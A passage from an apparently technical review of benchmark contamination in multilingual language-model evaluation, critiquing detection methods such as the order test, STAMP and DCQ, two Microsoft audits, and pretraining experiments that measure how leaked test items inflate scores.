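The original LLaMA3 gained 26 points on the easier questions, while every exposed copy lost at least 9. On ARC-Challenge, most exposed copies fell to about 26%, close to the 25% expected from choosing at random among four familiar right answers. The only exposed copy the method missed was the LLaMA3 copy trained on German ARC-Challenge questions, which gained slightly more than the original model.

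The results on MathQA are less convincing evidence that the method detects memorisation. The original LLaMA3 gained 13.6 points and the copies trained on translations gained only between 1 and 6, mostly because the copies already scored between 82% and 95% and had little room to improve. They corrected between 19% and 32% of the answers they had missed, a range that includes the original model's 23%.

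An outside tester also lacks the clean version of the model that made these comparisons possible. Without it, the clearest warning sign is a loss of points, and only 26 of the 42 translated copies lost any.

Real leaks are also partial. Suppose a fifth of MMLU had leaked, and the score changed by −17.0 points on the leaked questions, as it did for the English-trained LLaMA3, and by +26.3 points on the rest, as it did for the original LLaMA3. The overall change would be 0.2 × (−17.0) + 0.8 × 26.3 = +17.6 points. GLM4, one of 12 public models that Yao and colleagues tested, gained almost exactly that much, and they did not flag it on MMLU. A model with such a partial leak would probably gain even more, because most of the swapped-in options would come from questions it had never seen.

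Yao and colleagues concluded that one of those 12 models, Microsoft's small Phi-2, might be contaminated with MMLU because it gained only 1.2 points on the altered version. But Phi-2 scored 23.83% on the original questions and 25.02% on the altered ones, and guessing would be expected to score 25%. A model that had memorised MMLU should do well on the original questions. These scores are at least as likely to come from a failed evaluation, such as a prompt the model could not follow or a program that misread its answers.

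Their suspicion of GLM4 on ARC-Challenge has a different weakness, which is that the model had little room to improve. GLM4 gained 5.5 points, less than most of the others, but it started from 86.4% and could have gained at most 13.6. Strong models will often look suspicious on this measure, even if their training data was clean.

Abbas and colleagues trained four small models on Arabic translations of test items and found that two other detectors also failed. On MMLU, the AUROC of Min-K%++ was between 0.33 and 0.44 for every model and every amount of exposure. Values consistently below 0.5 suggest that the seen and unseen questions differed in some way unrelated to the Arabic training. The study has no Min-K%++ result for the models before exposure, so it cannot show whether the training changed the score.

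For TS-Guessing, Abbas and colleagues shuffled the options, hid a wrong one, and checked whether the model answered with the hidden option's original position. By chance, this would happen 25% of the time. Llama gave the original position for 26% of the questions at 10% exposure, 64% at 50% exposure and 46% at full exposure. Qwen stayed near chance or below. Gemma's rate fell from 32% to 4%, and Mistral's never exceeded 3%, even though its MMLU score had risen by 11 points. Rates that far below chance probably reflect how the models respond to the prompt rather than what they remember. None of the four models reproduced much of the hidden text.

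These failures are a problem for studies that use detectors to certify that a model is uncontaminated. For instance, *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) screened 14 models with Min-K%, the order test and TS-Guessing to find ones with no sign of exposure to a benchmark. A model trained on translated questions could easily pass these tests.

### Agreement between languages

Abbas and colleagues proposed Translation-Aware Contamination Detection (TACD) to detect exposure to translated test questions. The model answers each question in English, Arabic and French, and the tester counts how often all three answers agree. If a model guessed independently in each language, the second and third answers would each match the first a quarter of the time, so all three would agree about 6% of the time (1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16). TACD also includes a check for memorised answer positions, and its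 results stayed near chance.

| Model | Agreement with no Arabic test items | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18% | 38% | 53% | 35% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9% | 57% | 80% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27% | 43% | 72% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 28% | 31% | 31% |

The 1/16 baseline is much too low, because a model that answers a question correctly in all three languages also gives the same answer in all three. If a model scores 90% in each language, it misses 10% of the questions in each, so it answers at least 70% correctly in all three. Its agreement rate would be more than eleven times the baseline even if it had never been trained on a test item. All four small models were above 1/16 before they had been trained on any Arabic test items.

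Rising agreement with more exposure is better evidence, but the increases in agreement do not track the gains in accuracy. Mistral's accuracy on English MMLU rose the most, while its agreement rose the least. At full exposure, Gemma gave the same answer all three times on 85% of the questions but scored only 28% in English, so it must have repeated the same wrong answer on more than half of them. A tendency to choose the same letter would produce this pattern without any memorisation of the questions. Qwen's starting agreement of 9% is the average of three runs that differed widely, so its rise is hard to interpret.

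Abbas and colleagues describe TACD as a diagnostic, not as proof that a model trained on the test. They suggest that future work separate agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones. This would remove the most obvious way to mistake knowledge for contamination, although a misleading option can also lead a model to the same wrong answer in every language.

### Comparing results between languages

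To find out whether leaks favour English, researchers have to compare detection results across languages. But most detection methods are sensitive to language differences unrelated to the model's exposure to the test questions.

| Method | Access needed | What can differ between languages besides exposure |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap | Training data | How many ways translators word the same question |
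| Order test | Token probabilities | Sensitivity, but not the rate of false alarms |
| Min-K%++ | Token probabilities | Tokenisation and the model's fluency |
| TS-Guessing | Written answers | The model's ability to write the language |
| DCQ | Written answers | Quality of the decoys |
| STAMP, prepared before release | Token probabilities | Sensitivity, but not the rate of false alarms |
| STAMP, on questions already public | Token probabilities | Quality of the rephrasings |
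| Choice confusion | Written answers | Reading ability and room for improvement |

Raw likelihood scores are the least comparable across languages. A tokeniser designed mainly for English splits Igbo words into more pieces, and the later pieces of a word are often easy to predict, which raises the average probability. If the model is less fluent in Igbo than in English, it will predict the wording as a whole less well, which lowers the average. An Igbo question and its English original can therefore get different scores even if both, or neither, were in the training data.

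The order test avoids this by comparing the published order of the questions with shuffled orders of the same questions. Tokenisation and fluency affect both alike, so a p-value of 0.01 means the same in Igbo as in English, provided that the questions are exchangeable in both languages. STAMP has the same advantage if the benchmark's makers prepared for it in advance. But either test may be less sensitive in a language that the model handles badly. A positive result in English and a negative one in Igbo would show that the English file had leaked, but the Igbo file might have leaked too.

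The tester also has to run the test separately for each language, because a positive result from a pooled test does not show which language leaked. Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, applied the order test to several benchmarks with all their languages pooled.

Golchin and Surdeanu present DCQ as suitable for any language because it needs no probability threshold, but Uppadhyay and colleagues found that its decoys vary too much across tests for that. On average, the decoys differed from the originals by 48.1% for the English questions of Global-MMLU, but by only 5.8% for an Amharic mathematics test. When the decoys are almost identical to the original, even a model that has seen the question may do no better than chance. Smaller languages could then appear less contaminated than English merely because GPT-4.1, which wrote the decoys, is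 weaker in those languages.

Rephrasing questions that are already public could make a detector miss real exposure or report exposure that did not happen. In English, a model may prefer the fluent rephrasings even when it has seen the human originals. In Igbo, the rephrasings may be clumsy, in which case the model would prefer the originals whether or not it had seen them. Uppadhyay and colleagues add that the watermark depends on the tokeniser and may be weaker in languages whose words the tokeniser splits badly. They conclude that testers should validate a detector separately in each language.

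Choice confusion only requires the model to choose a letter, which should make it easier to use across languages than methods that require it to write text. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 could gain at most 7.1 points in English on Global-MMLU, compared with 23.3 in Igbo. A larger gain in Igbo would look like contamination in English even if neither version had leaked. Testers could account for this by also measuring the gain on new questions of similar difficulty in each language, but this would require writing new questions in Igbo.

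## What contamination audits of multilingual benchmarks found

Researchers at Microsoft have twice run these detectors on a large set of multilingual benchmarks. In 2024 they found signs of contamination almost everywhere. In October 2026, using different methods and mostly newer models, they found many signs of it on tests of mathematics and paraphrase but hardly any on tests of factual knowledge. Both results depend heavily on how the researchers adapted methods designed for English.

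### The 2024 audit

Ahuja and colleagues tested seven benchmarks for contamination using the order test, which checks whether a model assigns higher probability to a benchmark in its published order than in shuffled orders. They tested seven models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Gemma 2 9B, plus Aya 23 8B. The test flagged 45 of the 49 model–benchmark pairs. At the strict threshold they used (p < 0.0013), chance alone would rarely produce even one false positive in 49 tests.

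Some of the same researchers had already tested three older models, the instruction-tuned 7B versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, in *MEGAVERSE* (Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024). The last column of the table gives those results as the 2024 audit summarised them.

| Benchmark | Task | Flagged in the 2024 audit | Flagged among the older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES | Translation | 7 of 7 | – |
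| XNLI | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 |
| XQuAD | Finding the answer in a passage | 7 of 7 | 2 of 3 |
| XStoryCloze | Choosing the ending of a story | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 |
| PAWS-X | Judging whether two sentences mean the same | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| XCOPA | Choosing a likely cause or effect | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| XL-Sum | Summarising news articles | 5 of 7 | – |

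None of these benchmarks is a closed-book test of facts, so the audit has little direct bearing on the English lead on Global-MMLU. It also cannot show whether English examples leaked more than those in other languages, because the researchers ran a single test per benchmark on 5,000 examples spread evenly over all its languages.

Pooling the languages may also have invalidated the order test. The test is valid only if the examples were equally likely to appear in any order, and the researchers do not say how they arranged the languages. The test divides the 5,000 examples into 48 blocks of about 104 consecutive examples and shuffles each block. If the examples were grouped by language, about 14 of the XNLI blocks would contain the end of one language and the start of the next, because XNLI has 15 languages. Shuffling such a block would mix the two languages, and almost any model would assign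 the mixture a lower probability than the original order, whether or not it had been trained on XNLI. FLORES has about 200 languages, so every block would contain at least four.

Mixing the languages at random would have avoided this problem, but it would also have destroyed the published order and left the test with nothing to detect. Since 45 pairs tested positive, some order must have survived. But sorting by language cannot be the whole explanation, because XL-Sum has 44 languages, so nearly every block would cross a language boundary, and both Llama models still tested negative on it.

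Neighbouring examples in the same language can also be related. XQuAD has several questions about each passage, and a model usually assigns a higher probability to a repeated passage right after its first appearance than several examples later.

The usual way to catch such problems is a negative control, a model that cannot have seen the benchmark. Oren and colleagues used GPT-2 and BioMedLM as negative controls when they designed the test. The 2024 audit reports none, and all seven of its models are newer than all seven benchmarks.

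The positive results on multilingual benchmarks are also suspect because Oren and colleagues found little evidence of leaks when they ran the same test on eight English benchmarks. Llama 2 7B had p-values between 0.28 and 0.92 on seven of them. On the eighth, MMLU, its p-value was 0.014 after they removed 14 subject files that seemed to violate the test's assumption about order. Mistral 7B's results were similar, apart from a p-value of 0.001 on a school science test. But the instruction-tuned versions of these two models tested positive on three of the five multilingual benchmarks in the table. It would be odd if translated tests had leaked so much more than popular English ones, and a fault in how the multilingual examples were ordered seems at least as likely.

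The difference between older and newer models is better evidence of real leaks. None of the three older models tested positive on XNLI or XStoryCloze, while all seven newer ones did. A fault in the ordering should have affected both generations if the researchers arranged the examples the same way each time. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that newer models are more likely to have benchmark data in their training sets. They also infer that the leaks happened in pre-training, because the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model always gave the same result, but a fault in the ordering would produce that agreement too.

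### The 2026 audit

Uppadhyay and colleagues started from a catalogue of 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. They classed 56% of the datasets' language versions as translated from English, 36% as natively written and 8% as partly adapted. Only 35% of the datasets themselves are translations, so translated datasets must cover more languages on average. The share of natively written material is lowest, at about 20%, for the languages with the least digital text.

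Leaks are especially harmful to the evaluation of small languages. If a language appears in only one dataset and that dataset is a translation, a leak can undermine the only available evidence of how well models handle it. The paper puts the share of languages with a single dataset at 36%, but its count, 48 out of 219, is 22%.

They then tested seven models (Aya-Expanse in two sizes, Tiny-Aya-Global, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3 4B) with two methods. An adaptation of STAMP checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's published wording than to rephrasings of it. The Data Contamination Quiz (DCQ) asks the model to pick the original wording from among decoys. Unlike the 2024 audit, this one tested each language separately. The STAMP columns below count model–language pairs with a p-value under 0.05, and the last column gives the average share of originals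 that the models picked out.

| Benchmark | Release date in the audit | Pairs flagged by STAMP | Share flagged | DCQ recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (paraphrase) | November 2019 | 19 of 28 | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM (mathematics) | October 2022 | 35 of 77 | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM (mathematics) | May 2024 | 26 of 124 | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| IndicParam (knowledge) | November 2025 | 3 of 69 | 4.3% | 14.7% |
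| MMMLU (knowledge) | September 2020 | 2 of 98 | 2.0% | 19.6% |
| Global-MMLU (knowledge) | December 2024 | 5 of 292 | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| FLORES (translation) | June 2021 | 15 of 1,252 | 1.2% | – |
| INCLUDE (knowledge) | November 2024 | 3 of 308 | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| MILU (knowledge) | November 2024 | 0 of 77 | 0.0% | 21.7% |

Because the quiz has five options, Uppadhyay and colleagues set the recognition rate expected from guessing at 20%. Compared with that baseline, the models showed some recognition of PAWS-X and MGSM and almost none of the knowledge tests. They suggest that a benchmark's age and prominence strongly predict whether it has leaked.

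The table fits that explanation only loosely. FLORES is older than MGSM, yet its flag rate is among the lowest. The 2020 date for MMMLU is that of the English MMLU, but the audit tested only the translations, which OpenAI released in 2024. MMMLU fits the pattern if it is dated to 2024. But because the audit tested only its translations, it provides very little evidence about MMLU's English questions, which are the most likely to have leaked. Global-MMLU is the only test in the table that includes those questions, and English is just one of its 42 languages.

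### Fewer flags than chance would produce

On the four best-known multilingual knowledge benchmarks (Global-MMLU, MMMLU, INCLUDE and MILU), STAMP flagged 10 of 775 pairs, which is too few to be reassuring. Even if no model had seen any of the questions, about 5% of the pairs, or roughly 39, should have had a p-value under 0.05. Nine of the 10 flags were for Gemma 3 12B. The other six models had one flag between them in 666 pairs, where chance would produce about 33.

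Tests on parallel versions of the same questions are not independent, so the number of false alarms could vary considerably. But a shortfall this large suggests that something made the test less likely to flag a pair, whether or not the questions had leaked.

The likely cause is a departure from STAMP's design. Because the benchmarks were already public, Uppadhyay and colleagues used Qwen-3.5 397B to write nine paraphrases of each question and compared these with the published original. Rastogi and colleagues warn against this comparison because language models tend to prefer machine-written text. On MMLU, their word-counting classifier separated originals from rephrasings with an AUROC of 0.83, but the AUROC was only 0.53 when the same model had written both versions.

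If a model already prefers Qwen's fluent paraphrases, a leak will show up only if its effect outweighs that preference. Llama 3.1 8B provides a rough check for this bias. It came out in July 2024, before Global-MMLU, INCLUDE, MILU and IndicParam, so it cannot have trained on those benchmarks as published. An unbiased test would be expected to flag it about five times by chance in 107 tests on them, but there were no flags.

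Even when used as designed, STAMP might miss a leak of the size that matters here. Rastogi and colleagues found that it worked reliably when at least 40% of the questions had leaked, but searches of open training data have found about 13% to 29% of MMLU's English questions. STAMP's sensitivity also depends partly on hidden watermarks in the published and private versions. Without them, the p-value for a known MMLU leak rose from 0.0007 to 0.02. The human-written originals in the 2026 audit have no watermark. PaCoST, a different method that also compares originals with rephrasings, detected only one of the four leaks the STAMP researchers planted.

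So the low rates for the knowledge tests are weak evidence that the models were uncontaminated. The high rates for PAWS-X and MGSM are harder to dismiss, since those flags appeared despite a probable bias against them. All three flags on IndicParam belong to models released at least seven months before it, so they cannot be signs of the published benchmark in the training data. They may be false alarms, as three in 69 is about what chance would give, or the training data may have included the same questions from another source.

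### Recognition in English and in other languages

The quiz results allow a direct comparison between languages for five of the benchmarks. The researchers did not test English versions of INCLUDE, IndicParam or MMMLU.

| Benchmark | English | Average of other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriMGSM | 45.7% | 15.3% | 30.4 points |
| MILU | 37.9% | 18.6% | 19.3 points |
| PAWS-X | 47.6% | 30.1% | 17.5 points |
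| MGSM | 44.0% | 29.6% | 14.4 points |
| Global-MMLU | 26.1% | 16.6% | 9.5 points |

Recognition was higher in English every time, as one would expect if leaks favoured English. The difference was smallest on Global-MMLU, the benchmark for which the English lead is best documented. (The averages imply that the quiz covered only about ten or eleven of its 42 languages.)

Taken at face value, the Global-MMLU figures would still imply little score inflation. If guessing gives 20%, a rate of 26.1% means that the models recognised about 8% of the English questions. If a model has a clean score of 70% and recognition corrects half of the answers it would otherwise have missed on those questions, the inflation is 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 1.2 points. Uppadhyay and colleagues caution that recognition rates do not measure how much of a benchmark leaked, so this estimate only indicates the scale.

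The MILU results show that a benchmark can have a large English advantage in recognition without a general English lead in accuracy. Recognition was much higher for its English questions than for its questions in Indian languages, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the models Anthropic compared with it all scored higher on MILU in Hindi than in English. These were different models from the ones in the audit.

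The 20% guessing level is also doubtful, because it assumes that a guessing model picks all five options equally often. Most of the models almost never picked the fifth, "none of these", which raises the chance of guessing the original towards 25%. But the researchers put the original in positions that each model tended to avoid, which lowers the chance, sometimes by a lot. Phi-4 picked only 2.3% of the originals on AfriMGSM. The audit also reports the best rate over the positions tried, and with 100 questions in each language, luck alone could add a few points to that rate. Without each model's own guessing rate, nobody can tell whether 26.1% in English is a sign of exposure.

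#### Decoys of uneven quality

In some small languages, the decoys were almost identical to the originals, which can hide exposure. In English, they may have been too different, since GPT-4.1's decoys for Global-MMLU differed from the originals by nearly half. So many substitutions may well make a question read oddly, and a fluent model could pick out the original because it sounds more natural, even if it had never seen it.

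Eight of the 85 language versions had decoys that differed from the originals by less than 10%, and the researchers consider the low scores on these versions uninformative. Scores can also be too high, because a misspelled decoy is easier to reject. Overall, the quiz probably overstates recognition in English and understates it in languages that GPT-4.1 writes badly.

Gemma 3 12B was released in March 2025, eight months before IndicParam, but it picked out the original version of 36.0% of IndicParam's questions. This suggests how often a model can recognise originals without having seen the benchmark. Gemma's rates on MILU and INCLUDE were not much higher, at 36.6% and 40.6%. Some of IndicParam's questions may already have been online in another form. If not, Gemma was choosing the version that sounded right, and it may have done the same on the other two benchmarks.

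#### The name in the prompt

The benchmark's name in the quiz prompt also affects recognition. When the same 100 English questions appeared under the names AfriMGSM and MGSM, the recognition rate differed by 9.7 points on average, as large as the difference between English and the other languages on Global-MMLU.

But the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Across the seven models, recognition of those questions averaged 45.7% under one name and 44.0% under the other. The choice of name therefore seriously affects comparisons between individual models, but it is unlikely to explain why English came out ahead on all five benchmarks.

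#### Disagreement between the two methods

The two methods often disagree about which models had seen which tests, although they should broadly agree if both measured exposure. They disagree even on PAWS-X, where the overall evidence is strongest. STAMP flagged Tiny-Aya-Global in all four PAWS-X languages tested, but that model had the lowest recognition rate on the benchmark, 11.4%. Llama 3.1 8B had a recognition rate of 33.2% on PAWS-X, but STAMP flagged it in only one language. On the knowledge tests, STAMP flagged Gemma mostly on the two translations of MMLU, while Gemma's recognition rate was high on MILU and INCLUDE and close to 20% on the MMLU translations.

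On MILU's English questions, the models picked out 37.9% of the originals, the highest English rate on either knowledge test, but STAMP flagged none of the 11 languages for any model.

The STAMP results do not show whether English leaked more, because the published table gives only the number of flagged languages for each model, not their names. Even a full list would be hard to interpret, because Qwen's paraphrases are probably more fluent in English than in Yoruba or Telugu. That difference could hide English leaks in STAMP and exaggerate them in the quiz.

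These problems come from using English detection methods on other languages. Rastogi and colleagues validated STAMP on four English benchmarks, and Oren and colleagues also validated the order test on English benchmarks. Abbas and colleagues describe detection methods in general as largely limited to English benchmarks. Uppadhyay and colleagues want methods to be validated in each language and claims about multilingual contamination to rest on agreement between different methods. *MEGAVERSE* had reported the same difficulty with a similar quiz for GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Its results varied widely between languages on the same benchmark, and it named bad decoys as the suspected cause.

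The 2026 audit did not run the same quiz on newly written questions in each language, which would have been a direct check. The models' recognition rate on those questions would have been the true guessing level for that language, and only a higher rate on the benchmark questions would have pointed to a leak.

### Why the audits disagree about FLORES

The 2024 audit flagged all seven models on FLORES, while STAMP flagged only 1.2% of model–language pairs in 2026. The 2024 audit used the order test, which checks a model's probabilities for signs of memorisation. Uppadhyay and colleagues suggest that their method measured the effects of memorisation whereas earlier methods measured overlap in wording, but this distinction does not apply to the 2024 audit.

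Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in both audits. It tested positive for contamination on FLORES in 2024, in a test that pooled the languages. In 2026, STAMP flagged it in 3 of 204 languages, fewer than the ten or so expected by chance. Both results could be true if the model had learned the order of the sentences but not their exact wording, or if the leak was confined to a few languages. Neither explanation seems very likely for a benchmark that developers usually store as one file per language.

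Faults in both methods are a simpler explanation. FLORES is probably the worst case for a pooled order test because it has so many languages. Its sentences also have a natural order within each language. Some neighbouring sentences must come from the same text, because Belebele, a reading test, takes its short passages from FLORES. A model would prefer these sentences in the right order even if it had never seen FLORES. The 2026 figure may instead be too low. STAMP flagged 15 of 1,252 pairs, when chance alone should have produced about 63, so the bias against flagging seems to have affected FLORES too.

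Other evidence suggests that Llama 3.1 8B had little or no exposure to FLORES. In their study of memorised translations, Tan and colleagues used it as the model that had not trained on FLORES, and it showed none of the signs of memorisation that were clear in Bloomz. The 2024 result for Llama 3.1 8B was therefore probably a false positive. Bloomz, whose documented training data includes FLORES, would have been a good positive control for both audits, but neither tested it.

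### What developers disclose

Developers could avoid much of this guesswork by searching their own training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 models released between 2024 and 2026 (15 with open weights and 8 closed). They found no contamination analysis for 20 of the models (87%) and no multilingual benchmark results for eight.

The three exceptions were Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-OSS, all with open weights. This count may be too high, because the entry for Gemma is "quality reweighting", which sounds more like a way of selecting training text than a search for test questions, and the entry for GPT-OSS is the name of a benchmark. According to Uppadhyay and colleagues, all three developers used techniques designed for English and did not look for translated copies.

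The sample does not include every recent model, and some developers do better. The *K2-Horizon* report, for example, gives the number of MMLU matches found before cleaning, though that search would also have missed translations. A developer may also have checked for leaks without publishing the result.

Developers disclosed the least about closed models, where outsiders most need disclosure. The researchers gave each release one point for each of five kinds of information disclosed, including the languages in the training data and the results of any contamination test. Open-weight models averaged 2.47 points and closed models 0.75. None of the closed models' developers disclosed the mix of languages in the training data or reported a contamination result. The closed models include Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 16 points higher in English than in Igbo, and there is no published figure for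 how many of the questions were in its training data in either language.

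## How much leaked questions raise scores after large-scale training

How much leaked questions raise a score depends partly on r in the inflation formula, the chance that seeing an item corrects an answer the model would otherwise have missed. For MMLU, the estimates of r so far range from about 0.1 to about 0.95. The low estimate comes from Li and colleagues' comparison of leaked and clean items, and the high one comes from models that Yao and colleagues trained on the test 36 times. Several teams have narrowed this range by adding a known number of copies of test questions to otherwise ordinary pretraining data.

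### Translation tests added during pretraining

Kocyigit and colleagues did this with translation tests. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens of text, about 60% of it English. Before training, they searched this text for their test sentences and dropped the roughly 10% of test examples they found, which gave them a clean baseline. They then resumed training from saved copies of the partly trained baseline, mixing in test examples from the 2023 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition.

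They varied when the examples appeared (30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or spread evenly), how many copies there were, and whether the model saw the original sentence, its translation or both together. BLEU scores measure how closely a translation's wording matches a reference, so a model that recites the reference gets close to 100. The table shows English-to-German BLEU scores when the examples appeared late in training.

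| Test examples added | 1B model | 8B model | 8B model on unseen WMT 2024 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.71 | 30.95 | 24.01 |
| 10 copies, English side only | 21.82 | 31.57 | 23.77 |
| 10 copies, German side only | 21.30 | 33.09 | 24.14 |
| 1 copy, both sides | 23.37 | 34.34 | 25.13 |
| 10 copies, both sides | 25.60 | 40.64 | 25.87 |
| 100 copies, both sides | 28.70 | 47.55 | 26.14 |

Adding ten copies of both sides of the test examples late in training raised the 8B model's score by 9.7 points. The same model also gained 1.9 points on sentences it had never seen, probably because the examples were useful training data, so about 8 points came from memorising the test. The 1B model gained only 3.9 points. Across all the conditions with both sides, the larger model gained about 2.5 times as much as the smaller one on average. Adding only one side had little effect.

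The timing of exposure also mattered. In German-to-English translation with 100 copies, early exposure raised the 8B model's score to about 70, but the score fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Late exposure produced a lower peak but a higher final score. Spreading the copies evenly through training produced the largest lasting gain, and this probably matches real leaks most closely, since developers usually shuffle their web text.

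The researchers also added test examples in Yoruba, Wolof and Acehnese, three languages they had kept out of the training data. Even 100 copies did not raise scores. The 8B model, for example, scored 1.4 on translation from Yoruba into English without them and 1.3 with them. A model apparently needs some ability in a language before leaked examples can raise its score. In the better-represented languages, leaks raised scores more for translation out of English, where the models were weaker, than for translation into English. This fits the inflation formula, in which a lower clean score leaves more room for inflation.

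Each condition was a single training run, so the figures for any one language pair are uncertain. They also cannot be converted into accuracy on a factual test, because BLEU gives credit for every remembered phrase, while a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. But an answer letter is one token and a translation is dozens, so a model might need fewer copies to memorise the letter. The effect of length could be large. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), scores on mathematics problems that required a written solution rose sharply only at around 100 copies.

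The weak effect of a one-sided leak may carry over better to factual questions. Memorising a question without its answer helps a model little, much like memorising an English sentence without its German translation. If so, the best leak rate to use for MMLU is the share of questions that leaked with their answers, not the somewhat larger share that leaked in any form.

### Factual questions added in known numbers

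*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It trained pairs of English-only models, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text plus items from several benchmarks, with the correct answers attached. The benchmarks included MMLU and PopQA, a test of world knowledge in which the model writes a short answer. The researchers randomly chose whether each item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so leaked items were on average no easier or harder than clean ones. This removes the main weakness of comparisons like Li and colleagues'.

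Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, simulated 500-question tests in which 30% of the questions had leaked, using the largest pair of models (8 billion parameters, 500 billion training tokens). The next table shows the difference between the contaminated and clean models' scores. It also shows the value of r this implies for MMLU, given the 8B model's score of about 54% on MMLU in a separate evaluation.

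| Copies of each leaked item | Error in MMLU score | Error in PopQA score | Implied r on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 points | 2.4 points | 0.13 |
| 16 | 6.4 points | 11.6 points | 0.46 |
| 64 or 256 | 13.1 points | 24.0 points | 0.95 |

With a single copy, r is close to the estimate of about 0.1 from Li and colleagues' data on Llama-2 70B. With 64 or more copies, it matches the estimate from training a model on the test 36 times. The two older estimates are therefore compatible, and the number of copies could explain most of the difference between them.

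These values are slightly too high, because the errors are root-mean-square averages over 1,000 simulated tests and include some random variation. The excess matters most for the single-copy figure. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reanalysed the same pair of models and found a difference of about 2 points even on questions that neither had seen. After correcting for this difference, it found that the benefit of a leak rose with every increase in the number of copies.

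At 16 copies or more, the PopQA errors are nearly twice as large as the MMLU errors. If 30% of the questions leaked, the score could rise by at most 30 points, so a 24-point rise means the model went from getting fewer than one in five of the leaked questions right to getting nearly all of them. Short-answer tests have more room for inflation because models cannot guess from a list of options and their clean scores are lower.

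Difficulty has a similar effect. Leaking 64 or 256 copies of MMLU questions changed the score by only 0.5 points when the questions were easy for the clean model, but by 29.2 points when they were hard.

Memorising some test items did not raise the Hubble models' scores on items with no copies in the training data, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some versions of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. Wei, Godbole and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of MMLU questions, and these models could not answer the originals. If a leaked question does not help a model answer a reworded version in English, it seems unlikely to help with a translation into Igbo. But the paraphrase models were trained on only 100 billion tokens, and an 8B model trained on that much text scored just 28% on MMLU, barely above guessing. The paraphrase models may have been too weak at multiple-choice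 questions to use what they had learned, since they did recall personal details from paraphrased biographies.

### How models forget leaked questions

A model that sees a test item early in training may have mostly forgotten it by the end. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, using a mix of seven benchmarks that included MMLU. They expressed training length in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

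At one Chinchilla, a model with 774 million parameters got 49% of unseen questions right, 65% of those it had seen four times and 81% of those it had seen twelve times. Longer training reduced the gap. For a model with 124 million parameters, twelve copies raised the score by 18 points at two Chinchillas but had no detectable effect at fifteen. When the researchers added all the copies near the start and then trained on new text for another five Chinchillas, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones.

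*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the forgetting experiment and mostly confirmed its result, except that 144 copies still had a significant effect after the same amount of further training. Forgetting also seems to require new text. When Bordt and colleagues kept reusing the same 100 million tokens, the model stopped forgetting before the effect of the leak had disappeared.

They also tested OLMo-7B, an open model of more realistic size. Adding four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained version raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. About 2 points of inflation remained on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

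Experiments like this are too expensive to repeat on the largest models, so Bordt and colleagues used training settings to estimate how much those models forget. Most developers use weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step, gradually erasing the contribution of earlier steps. The share of a contribution that remains is the product of (1 − learning rate × weight decay) over all later steps. By this estimate, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B only the first 10%. The true shares may be larger, because the small models forgot faster than weight decay alone would predict, but the calculation does not show that a very large model forgets most of its training data.

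Researchers disagree about which timing has the most lasting effect. Kocyigit and colleagues and Bordt and colleagues both found the strongest memorisation when copies were spread evenly through training. In the Hubble experiments, 1B models memorised more when all the copies came in the last quarter of training, and they memorised nothing when all the copies came in the first quarter. All three teams agree that early exposure has the least effect.

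The amount of other training text also matters. The same number of copies had less effect on the Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens than on those trained on 100 billion. The 8B models in the two pretraining experiments had relatively short training, with about twice the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens for Kocyigit and colleagues and just under four times for Hubble. Llama 3 70B was trained on more than ten times the optimal number for its size. A given number of copies would probably have less effect on a commercial model than in these experiments, unless the model's greater size made up for it.

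### Estimates from ordinary training runs

Developers rarely train a second model without the leaked items, so they usually estimate the gain by comparing scores on test items that overlap with the training data to scores on items that do not. According to Bordt and colleagues, the Llama 3 team estimated gains of up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag. These gains are large, but neither benchmark mainly tests factual knowledge.

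Leaked questions have raised scores less in smaller models. *HRM-Text* (2026) used the Llama method on models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters and found no significant effect in the smaller one and a possible marginal benefit in the larger one, on a reading test. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) removed the leaked items from three test sets of spoken questions and compared the change in accuracy with the change from removing the same number of items at random. The drop in accuracy was significant for one combination of training data and test set, and the overall effect was small.

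These comparisons depend on the threshold the developer uses to separate leaked test items from clean ones. In 2024, Aaditya Singh and colleagues proposed a method for choosing it. For each of many possible thresholds, the method calculates how much higher the model scores on the full test than on the items classed as clean, then divides this gain by the standard error of the clean score. The threshold with the highest result is used.

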